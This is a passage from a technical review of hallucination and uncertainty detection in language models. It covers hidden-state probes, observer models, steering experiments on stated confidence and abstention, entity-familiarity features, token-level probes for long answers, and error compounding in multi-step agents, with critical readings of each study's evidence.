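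Rathmayr and colleagues also applied their RAGTruth probes to HaluEval without retraining. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The question-answering result would be stronger evidence on another dataset, since text similarity alone reached 0.98 on HaluEval in PARALLAX. Matching text is legitimate for a system that checks whether a source supports the response, but a detector meant to identify what the model doesn't know should not have access to the answer.

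### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Even a benchmark without flaws can overstate how well a probe will work on other questions. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested this with nineteen kinds of probe input, five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and seven datasets. Three of the datasets have short-answer questions, two have yes-or-no questions, and two are multiple choice. The researchers trained each probe on roughly 800 answers from one dataset, then tested it on held-out questions from that dataset, on another dataset with the same answer format, and on datasets with a different format.

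| Input to a linear probe | Same dataset, five models | New dataset, same format, Qwen3-8B | Different format, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state of last token, last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
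| Token entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

The lookback ratio is the share of attention that each part of the model gives to the prompt rather than to the answer so far. It did as well as raw hidden states on familiar data and slightly better on a new dataset with the same format, but was close to chance when the format changed. A probe on raw states or attention can learn patterns specific to one answer format, such as short factual answers, and these patterns mean something else when the model has to write "yes" or "no".

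Internal variance compresses the whole answer into three numbers. One is token entropy. Another, circular variance, measures how much the layers' average hidden states differ in direction:

circular variance = 1 − length of the average of the layers' unit vectors

If every layer's vector points the same way, the result is 0. For two layers at right angles, it is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The third number applies the log-determinant from EigenScore to the layers of one answer instead of to several sampled answers. Because the probe has only three inputs, it has little capacity to memorize a format. It does worse on familiar questions than a probe that uses raw hidden states, but in these tests its performance barely dropped on unfamiliar ones.

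Srey and colleagues conclude that compressed inputs hold up better, but their table supports this only for internal variance, not for compression in general. On new data, the ten highest token probabilities lost much of their accuracy, and token entropy ranked answers worse than chance. The log-determinant alone did better on a different format (0.661) than on familiar data (0.529), which the researchers attribute to instability. A probe with a single input mainly learns whether high values indicate right or wrong answers, and it sometimes learns the wrong direction. Internal variance is adapted from the researchers' own earlier method, and the ranking of the inputs changed substantially when they repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B. The study gives operators reason to test on a different format and to treat internal variance as a promising candidate.

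Output probabilities look weaker here than in the earlier comparisons, where sequence probability often matched or beat more complex scores. This may be partly because Srey and colleagues average over all the tokens in an answer. In several datasets, those tokens include the "Answer:" that the model has to write before its choice.

PARALLAX also tested DRIFT on datasets that DRIFT had not been trained on, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.31, well below chance, to 0.73. These figures may be unreliable, because the same table lists only 0.640 for DRIFT trained and tested on HaluEval, while the main results give 0.96 for that dataset.

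In Srey and colleagues' tests, replacing linear probes with small neural networks improved results for some weak inputs but generally worsened them on new datasets. Labels beyond the first 128 to 256 brought only modest gains, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu similarly found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best results on TruthfulQA with 250 labels. Both findings about labels concern familiar questions, and they suggest that marking a few hundred answers from the system's own traffic is more worthwhile than collecting many thousands from elsewhere. Rathmayr and colleagues also found that probes trained on 15,090 matching examples did better on RAGTruth than probes trained on up to 428,619 question-answering examples labelled for correctness, although the two sets of probes differed in other ways too.

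Those few hundred labels have to be accurate. Srey and colleagues compared automatic grades with a person's on 100 answers to science questions. ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping wording, agreed with the person on 55%, while a language model acting as judge agreed on 94%. Bad labels can also make a probe look better than it is. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that rough automatic rules for correctness created a pattern that probes could learn and carry over to new data. A good result on a second dataset is therefore not enough to validate a probe if the same grading rule produced both sets of labels. Villuri and colleagues also found that ten simple measurements of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes on new data.

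### Reading another model's hidden states

The observer in Rathmayr and colleagues' experiment did not write the response it read. Its hidden states can reflect how well the response fits the passages, how plausible the wording is, and the observer's own knowledge. They can reflect the writer's uncertainty only where it affected the text.

Other observer experiments fit this account. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which preceded the grounding probes, trained linear probes on observers that read news summaries. It measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are unsupported with the share of unsupported passages that the probe flags. With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, F1 was 0.98 on the summaries but 0.70 on a set of artificial contradictions. The probe's performance evidently depends heavily on what the observer has to detect in the text.

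Villuri and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Most of this information had also reached the output, where the gap between the raw scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887. The gap was smaller for invalid conclusions but still favoured "yes", and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was less than 0.01 higher than that of the raw scores.

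A probe on Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from a different family, did even better on the same conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.990. Any capable reader can judge from the text alone whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so this result doesn't measure how uncertain the first model was.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for information that only the answering model has. They trained probes on either that model's hidden states or another model's, read before any answer, to predict whether the answering model would be correct. On full sets of factual questions, probes on the model's own states scored at most 0.021 higher in AUROC than the best alternative, and often slightly lower. This is probably because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe can do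 well by recognizing difficulty.

The researchers then tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, averaged over layers, probes on the answering model's own states now did better by 0.015 to 0.034 than probes on the other model's states. They had no consistent advantage in mathematics. This selection puts probes on the other model's states at a disadvantage, because signs that the other model would get a question right now predict that the answering model will get it wrong. The gap is good evidence that a model's states contain some information about its factual recall that another model's states lack, but it overstates what an operator would gain on ordinary traffic.

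A smaller model can sometimes detect hallucinations in a larger model's responses about as well as the larger model's own internal states can. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. Three of five classifiers located these tokens in Mistral 7B's responses better when they used the internal states of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, than when they used Mistral's own. With the best classifier for each model, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, was 0.242 for SmolLM2 and 0.221 for Mistral, compared with 0.005 for chance. But the test set contained only 57 such tokens and the researchers ran each test once, so the result supports rough parity at most.

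Some models are less suitable than others for checking a given model's text. Srey and colleagues ran factual claims written by Qwen3-8B through other models. A probe on internal variance scored 0.681 with Qwen3-8B's own states, 0.687 with those of the smaller Qwen3-4B and 0.643 with those of Gemma 3 12B. The lookback ratio scored 0.614, 0.659 and 0.441 with the same three models.

Asking the observer directly works less well than probing it. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of their four observers whether the passages failed to support any part of a response, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728. They conclude that the hidden states contain information missing from the observer's answer. But the probe was trained on 15,090 labeled responses, while the question was a single untuned prompt, so training may explain part of the difference.

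It often doesn't matter to the operator of a deployed system whether the probe measures the writer's uncertainty or the quality of the text. An observer works with closed models and can stay in place when the operator changes the writer. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one writer out of the training data, the probe's AUROC on that writer's responses changed by no more than about 0.02. An observer may also catch a self-consistent error, provided it has not learned the same mistake.

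The distinction matters most when the text doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. If a model guesses an obscure person's birthday, "3 July" looks as plausible as the true date to an observer that doesn't know it either. The hidden states of the model that wrote the answer might show that it was guessing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) offers tentative evidence of such a signal. The paper studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, and read those states early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer. Once the baseline included answer length, token confidence and question difficulty, the hidden states added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty cannot explain the second result, but differences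 in the partial reasoning might, and an observer could read that reasoning too.

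## Experiments that alter confidence inside the model

If a probe can predict correctness from hidden states, the states contain information related to correctness, but the model may not use that information when it answers, states its confidence or abstains. For example, a probe might detect that a question is about football, a topic on which the model often errs, even if the topic doesn't affect the model's stated confidence.

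To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers change its hidden states as it runs and watch what happens to the output:

- **Steering** adds a chosen vector to a hidden state. The vector is often the difference between the average states for two kinds of question, such as those the model answers with high and low confidence.
- **Patching** damages part of the input so that the output changes, then restores one original hidden state. If the original output partly returns, that state carries information that affects it.
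- **Swapping** replaces a hidden state with the state from the same position in another question.

Any large disturbance can change a model's output, so these tests need controls. Researchers usually make the same change at a neighbouring token, or add a random vector of the same size.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all three techniques on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They gave the model a TriviaQA question and its earlier answer, then had it pick one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning first. The resulting confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

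A model asked to rate its confidence in an answer might compute the rating only at the end of the prompt, from the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer ends and retrieve the result when it produces the rating. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities using the model's hidden state at the line break immediately after the answer. That state can't depend on later tokens, so it can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes afterward.

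To make a steering vector, the researchers took 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones:

v = average state for high confidence − average state for low confidence

new state = old state + α × v

The vector v was scaled to 3% of the length of the hidden state, and α was set to 2 or 5. Adding the vector at the line break raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, where the model is about to give its label, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

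The patching test replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which lowered stated confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none of it.

Given these results, the line break could still store the content of the answer, which the model judges later. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with the swap experiment. In 400 high-confidence cases, they replaced the state at the line break with one from another question, which had either high or low confidence. They did the same for 400 low-confidence cases, some of them repeats because the model had given only 221 low-confidence ratings. They matched the questions and answers for length.

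The rating moved toward the donor's confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. This effect was strongest at layer 26 and absent at the next token. If the line break held only content, high- and low-confidence donors should have disrupted the rating about equally.

Another test blocked attention between chosen tokens, twelve layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When the final colon could not attend to the line break, up to about 21% of ratings changed. When it could not attend directly to the question and answer, about 10% changed, the same as in the control. This is good evidence that the model does not calculate its rating at the last minute. But most ratings stayed the same without the direct link to the line break, and with the longer prompt, blocking that link had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information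 can also travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between.

Their conclusion that models automatically evaluate answers while generating them goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In the main experiments, the model was reading an answer rather than writing it, and the prompt began with a statement that the model had given this answer before. That statement may itself trigger an evaluation. The experiments show that the evaluation precedes the request for a rating, but not that it happens every time the model answers a user.

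The strongest steering also moved hidden states slightly outside their usual range, although the paper describes these shifts as within it. The steered states' cosine similarity to the original states fell to about 0.992, while about 95% of natural pairs at that position had a similarity of at least 0.998. General disruption is still unlikely to explain the changed ratings, because equally large shifts at the next token did not change them.

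The main pattern also appeared with numerical ratings, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen2.5 7B, where steering had less effect. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but replacing the state there with an average did not disrupt the ratings, apparently because the model's written reasoning carried the same information.

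### More than token probability, but not more accurate

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether stated confidence only reflects how probable the answer's tokens were. They summarized the token probabilities in six ways, including their average, their lowest value and the value for the first token. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38 percentage points.

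Interventions supported the same conclusion. The hidden state just before the answer produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, yet steering, patching or averaging that state did not change stated confidence. The 38-point figure may still overstate what the model uses, because it comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering at the line break worked best.

Even with the additional information, stated confidence was worse at detecting errors than length-adjusted sequence probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. A signal can affect what the model says about an answer and still be worse than a simple output score at identifying errors.

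The study also found information that a probe can decode but the model does not appear to use. Probes at the token after the line break could predict both correctness and stated confidence, but none of the interventions there had any effect. A researcher who relied on probes alone might have concluded that this token helps produce the model's rating. The distinction matters less to an operator who only wants to flag errors, because a probe can make useful predictions from information that the model does not use.

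### From confidence to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on their confidence by studying abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases and used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options.

In the first phase, the models had to answer every question, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, which they calibrated on a separate set of questions, and asked for a stated confidence in a separate prompt.

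The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time and got 69.1% of the remaining questions right. Its calibrated token probability from the first phase predicted abstention much better than did the question's difficulty or wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. The confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain varied widely, from about 38% for Gemma to 67% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek.

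The third phase tested cause and effect by steering Gemma on 500 questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The table gives results at the strongest settings, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The last two rows follow from the first two.

| | Steered toward low confidence | Steered toward high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
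| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

Steering Gemma toward high confidence made it answer more often but not more accurately. It answered 59.5% more of the questions and got about half of these right. Its accuracy was 53.7%, close to the 55.1% it had achieved in the first phase, when it could not abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This division is less informative than it looks, because the steering vector may partly represent the abstention option itself. The team built the vector by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the margin was small. Gemma also always chose the most probable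 option, so shifting probability away from abstaining is nearly the same as making it abstain less. The experiment shows that the vector controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the vector does so by changing an estimate of correctness.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but most did not apply it literally. At a calibrated token probability of 80%, a model that followed the instruction exactly would be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was also 80%. The fitted thresholds for this even split were 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

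Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. An operator who needs a precise cut-off should therefore apply it in software outside the model.

### What the states before an answer reveal

The hidden states involved in abstention predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma's state at the last token before its answer, where they had also steered the model. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated token probability. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma's token probability, apparently on the calibration questions, so 0.62 may be a low baseline.

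The same states were much better at predicting whether Gemma would abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers adjusted for calibrated token probability and stated confidence. After the same adjustment, the probe's correctness score predicted abstention at chance level (0.51). The states must contain something else that affects abstention, but the researchers could not identify it. Question difficulty, topic and the probabilities of the four options did not explain it.

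Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. But it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. The models' decisions seem to depend partly on a less accurate signal than one already available in their outputs, so a model's choice to abstain may not make the best use of its uncertainty.

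### Features for known and unknown names

One signal that affects whether a model answers is whether it recognizes the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

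hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, often called a feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. The vector b is constant. For any one token, most features have zero activity.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active for known and unknown entities. A feature that was active for 90% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 for films. To find features that applied to all four types of entity, they chose those with the highest minimum score across the types. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one such feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan"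 and "20 Angry Men".

Adding the unknown-name feature to the chat version of this model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but adding the known-name feature led it to make up an answer. Across the whole test, however, the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly.

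These interventions were much stronger than those in Kumaran and colleagues' study of stated confidence. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, compared with 6% to 15% of their length in that study's main tests. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also did the reverse, altering the model's weights so that no component could add to the hidden states in the direction of the unknown-name feature, and refusals fell sharply. This is more convincing evidence that the model uses the feature, because it doesn't depend on adding an unnaturally large vector.

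The features also affect how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, some attention heads copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced the attention these heads gave to the name, and adding the known-name feature increased it. Both features came from the base model, before chat training had taught it to refuse, so the researchers infer that chat training used an existing recognition mechanism.

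A model may recognize a footballer's name, having seen it thousands of times, without knowing his birthday. Anthropic researchers have since described a related mechanism in Claude, where a circuit for saying "I don't know" is active by default and a known-entity feature switches it off. They suggest that hallucinations often occur when this feature suppresses the circuit by mistake. This could happen when a question asks for a fact the model doesn't know about a name it recognizes.

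Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors on questions a chat model answered rather than refused. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one feature, read before the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. This test excluded questions about basketball players because the model refused nearly all of them. In ordinary web text, the same feature was active in passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

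Later papers continue both lines of research. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats familiarity as a matter of degree and extends the research to Polish and to steering refusals. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines why models hallucinate when they could abstain.

### Why steering did not correct wrong answers

If steering can make a model more or less willing to answer, it might also turn wrong answers into right ones. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the seven models whose probes it had compared with output confidence. For each model, the researchers took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. They added this difference at the probe's best layer, just before the first token of the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became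 right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

The researchers suggest that the direction may be associated with errors without helping to cause them, or that the intervention may have been too crude. It used one layer, one token and a fixed strength, so a change spread over several layers or tokens might have worked. They can't tell from their data which explanation is correct.

A result of exactly zero also raises questions about the test. Roy and colleagues report the same result when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, although resampling alone would normally correct some wrong answers by chance. They do not report how often steering changed an answer or made a right answer wrong. If steering left most outputs unchanged or made them unusable, the experiment provides little evidence about what the direction represents.

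A more basic reason to expect few corrections is that, at a given strength, the researchers added the same vector for every question, and a single vector can't contain both Charles Babbage's birthplace and a film's director. It can correct an answer only if the model has already learned the right one and the vector makes the model more likely to give it. This could happen with popular misconceptions, where a model may have learned both the myth and the truth. Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention (2023), which also steers along directions found by probes, improved results on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

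The failure to correct errors is therefore compatible with the large changes in abstention in Gemma. To make a model abstain, steering only has to favour a refusal, which is a possible response to any question. For example, it can stop the model from guessing an obscure birthday without supplying the correct date. Roy and colleagues counted only right answers as successes, so their results would not have shown a change from a wrong answer to a refusal. Six of their seven models were also base models, which had no post-training to teach them when to refuse.

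Steering a model toward caution is useful only if it withholds mainly wrong answers. In Gemma, answers at the lowest confidence setting were right about 59% of the time, and the extra answers it gave at the highest setting were right about 51% of the time. Steering therefore separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, even though it requires full access to the model. An operator can also reduce coverage by raising the threshold on an output score, so steering is worth the extra work only if it leaves fewer errors at the same coverage.

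## Tests on long answers and multi-step agents

Most of the experiments so far gave a single score to each short answer. Suppose a model instead writes a page about Charles Babbage that contains 40 names, dates and places, eight of them wrong. If an evaluator marks a page as wrong whenever it contains an error, almost every page gets marked wrong and the labels carry little information. If a system withholds the page, the reader loses 32 correct details. A score of 80% might correctly estimate the share of details that are right, but the reader still wouldn't know which eight to check. Length-adjusted sequence probability can hide one doubtful word even in a short sentence, and it is less sensitive still over several hundred tokens.

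The obvious remedy is to split the text into claims and score each one, but sampling methods then need a lot of computation. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes an answer with about 25 claims and ten further sampled answers of similar length. Comparing each claim in the original answer with every claim in the other ten takes 10 × 25², or 6,250, comparisons for a single prompt.

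### Scoring every token

A probe can score each token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation, but labels for training the probe are hard to get. Fact-checking programs usually rewrite a text as a list of separate claims, and a rewritten claim no longer corresponds to particular tokens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled entities, such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries in the original text.

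The researchers prompted models for long, detailed answers, using an existing set of 2,280 questions called LongFact and a new set ten times larger, LongFact++. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in the answers and labelled each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinations, so they probably included some true but obscure details.

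Their linear probe reads the hidden state of each token near the top of the model, 95% of the way through the layers, and estimates the probability pᵢ that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The training loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × sum over tokens of wᵢ × BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × sum over entities of BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in the entity)

Here y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln p when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere.

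The loss has a second part because labelled phrases are often longer than the error. Suppose the phrase "born in 2002" is wrong only in its last two digits, and the probe gives its four tokens scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first part of the loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.20 + 0.11 = 5.91, and most of that penalizes the probe for giving correct tokens low scores. The second part is only 0.11. Training raises ω gradually from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token, and later one high score in each wrong phrase is enough. In a correct phrase, every token must score low.

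A second version adds adapters, small trainable matrices inside the model's layers, and trains them together with the probe. Adapters can change what the model writes as well as what the probe detects, so the researchers penalized changes to the model's output probabilities. With a strong penalty, the adapted Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.890 on LongFact, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in 52.8% of comparisons.

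The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, except under semantic entropy. The researchers used neither MATH nor HealthBench, a set of medical questions, for training.

| Score | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
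| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

This is the clearest advantage for hidden states in any comparison so far, and it is largest on long text. Some of the advantage reflects how hard it is to adapt semantic entropy to long text. For each entity, the software kept the text before it, drew ten continuations and measured how much they differed in meaning. If the earlier text leads the model into a mistake, the continuations may all agree on a false detail. If many different details would be true at that point, the continuations may disagree although none is wrong. A better adaptation might therefore score higher than 0.71.

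The probes also learned from about 25,000 labelled answers, while the other scores in the table used no labels, but training alone does not seem to explain the gap. When the researchers asked the models whether a sentence in their own answer contained a hallucination, AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. Fine-tuning the models on labelled examples of this question barely helped, although Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or training set might have worked better. A classifier that used only the text would have been a useful control, because such classifiers did well against probes on short questions.

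The advantage was less consistent on short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.938 and the linear probe 0.918. All the trivia results are high partly because the researchers removed questions that the model got right on some of its five attempts and wrong on others.

Even the best probe, the one with adapters, misses many errors. On LongFact, it found 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. At those rates, it would flag about six of the eight wrong details on the page about Babbage and about three of the 32 correct ones. That could help an editor decide what to check first, but the researchers consider it too unreliable for production use.

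### Label noise and transfer

A person checked 50 of the labelled entities and agreed with Claude's label on 84%. The sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a larger check, the researchers reworded Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. The labelling system caught 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it extracted.

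The labelling system correctly labelled every inserted error it extracted, so all the errors it missed were in text it had not extracted. This affects the AUROCs because the evaluation scores only extracted entities, so the missed errors don't count against the probe. The same system labelled both the training and test answers, so a probe can score higher by learning that system's biases, such as a tendency to label obscure details as errors. Relabelling 224 test answers with Claude Opus 4 changed AUROC by only about 0.01, but two models from the same developer may share these biases.

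Entity labels also fit some errors poorly. For example, a sentence can falsely say that a real academy elected a real person. The labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues do not claim to detect these errors reliably.

Probes trained on long text came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia. But on long text, the trivia-trained probes stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long text, no matter how many trivia questions the researchers added. An operator who wants to monitor long answers therefore needs labelled long answers, which are much more expensive to make.

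The labels can come from a model other than the operator's own. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on those of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes with adapters also worked on other models' text, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Larger models made better detectors, and smaller models' answers were easier to check. Much of the signal must therefore come from reading the text with good background knowledge, as with the observer models that checked answers against documents. This means the size of the advantage on long answers doesn't measure how well a model represents its own uncertainty.

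Token scores can also be used to score a whole answer. *CORTEX* (2026), which detects statements unsupported by retrieved documents, gives each answer the highest score among its tokens. This method was competitive with detectors trained on whole answers, but some of those detectors did well enough to suggest that judging a whole answer also requires information spread across the text.

### Long outputs with an exact answer key

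Noisy labels leave some doubt about any result on factual text. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks with exactly one correct long output, which a program can compute. Its benchmark, SALT, includes multiplying matrices, predicting what a piece of code returns, and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement. The paper tests more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compares scores based on token probabilities with stated confidence. The main comparison does not cover probes or repeated samples.

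Token probabilities were better than stated confidence at both calibration and discrimination, but they were poor at finding the wrong items within one output. When Amit and colleagues compared only items from the same output, such as the entries of one matrix, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7. Pooling items from many outputs can hide this weakness, because separating easy problems from hard ones also raises the AUROC. The AUROCs from Obeso and colleagues appear to be pooled in this way, so they may overstate how well a probe finds the wrong details in a single output.

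In pooled tests, whole lines were easier to rank than single items. Length may partly explain this. Longer lines fail more often, because every item in a line must be right, and they also have lower total log probabilities. Still, an operator could reasonably use these scores to choose which table rows to recalculate.

Amit and colleagues found that reasoning before answering made models more accurate and better calibrated but reduced AUROC by 23% on average. They attribute the better calibration to the higher accuracy. Podolak and Verma had found that reasoning improves AUROC, but they measured the model's stated confidence, while Amit and colleagues scored only the tokens of the final answer. After reasoning, a model can copy its result into the final answer with near certainty, even if the reasoning was wrong.

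SALT also examined how errors spread. When 15% of the earlier items in an output were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. Some of these errors come from scoring items by position, since one dropped DNA letter can make many later letters count as wrong. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, the researchers corrected or corrupted earlier letters in DNA outputs and had the models write the next letter again. Corruption lowered accuracy by more than correction raised it. The accuracy of the whole output so far had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten letters alone.

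### Reliable steps and reliable runs

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message, and reads the result of each before choosing the next one. The operator mainly wants to know whether the whole run will succeed. Confidence scores for individual steps are not enough to determine that, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

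Suppose a run has ten steps and succeeds only if all ten do. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the agent always states 95% confidence. In 100 such runs, 50 of the 1,000 steps fail. The number of successful runs depends on how those failures are spread across the runs.

| Pattern of errors | Calculation | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.95¹⁰ | about 60% |
| Always in the same runs | 1 − 0.05 | 95% |
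| Never two in the same run | 1 − 10 × 0.05 | 50% |

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact relation for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ is positive when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. With two steps at 95%, the chance that both succeed is 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ. ρ cannot be estimated from the confidence in each step, however well calibrated. Multiplication gives the right answer if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. Those chances are hard to estimate late in a long run, because few runs get that far without an error. The calculation also assumes that an agent can never repair a failed step, but many agents can.

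Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out tasks such as fetching objects. A planning program calculated how many more actions the task needed before and after each step, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that number. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of runs would have no errors in those steps. The actual figure was 62%, so the errors were concentrated in fewer runs than independence would imply.

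Overconfidence in the individual steps can matter more than dependence between them. In a separate test, the researchers chained four unrelated questions and multiplied the stated confidence in each answer. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, the effect of dependence was about a tenth that of overconfidence.

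Fitting a score to whole runs avoids the multiplication. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this with features such as the trend in token confidence across steps and its largest sudden drop. Sampling is less practical for agents because ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations, and an operator cannot safely repeat a run that sends messages or deletes files.

### Stated confidence against the step number

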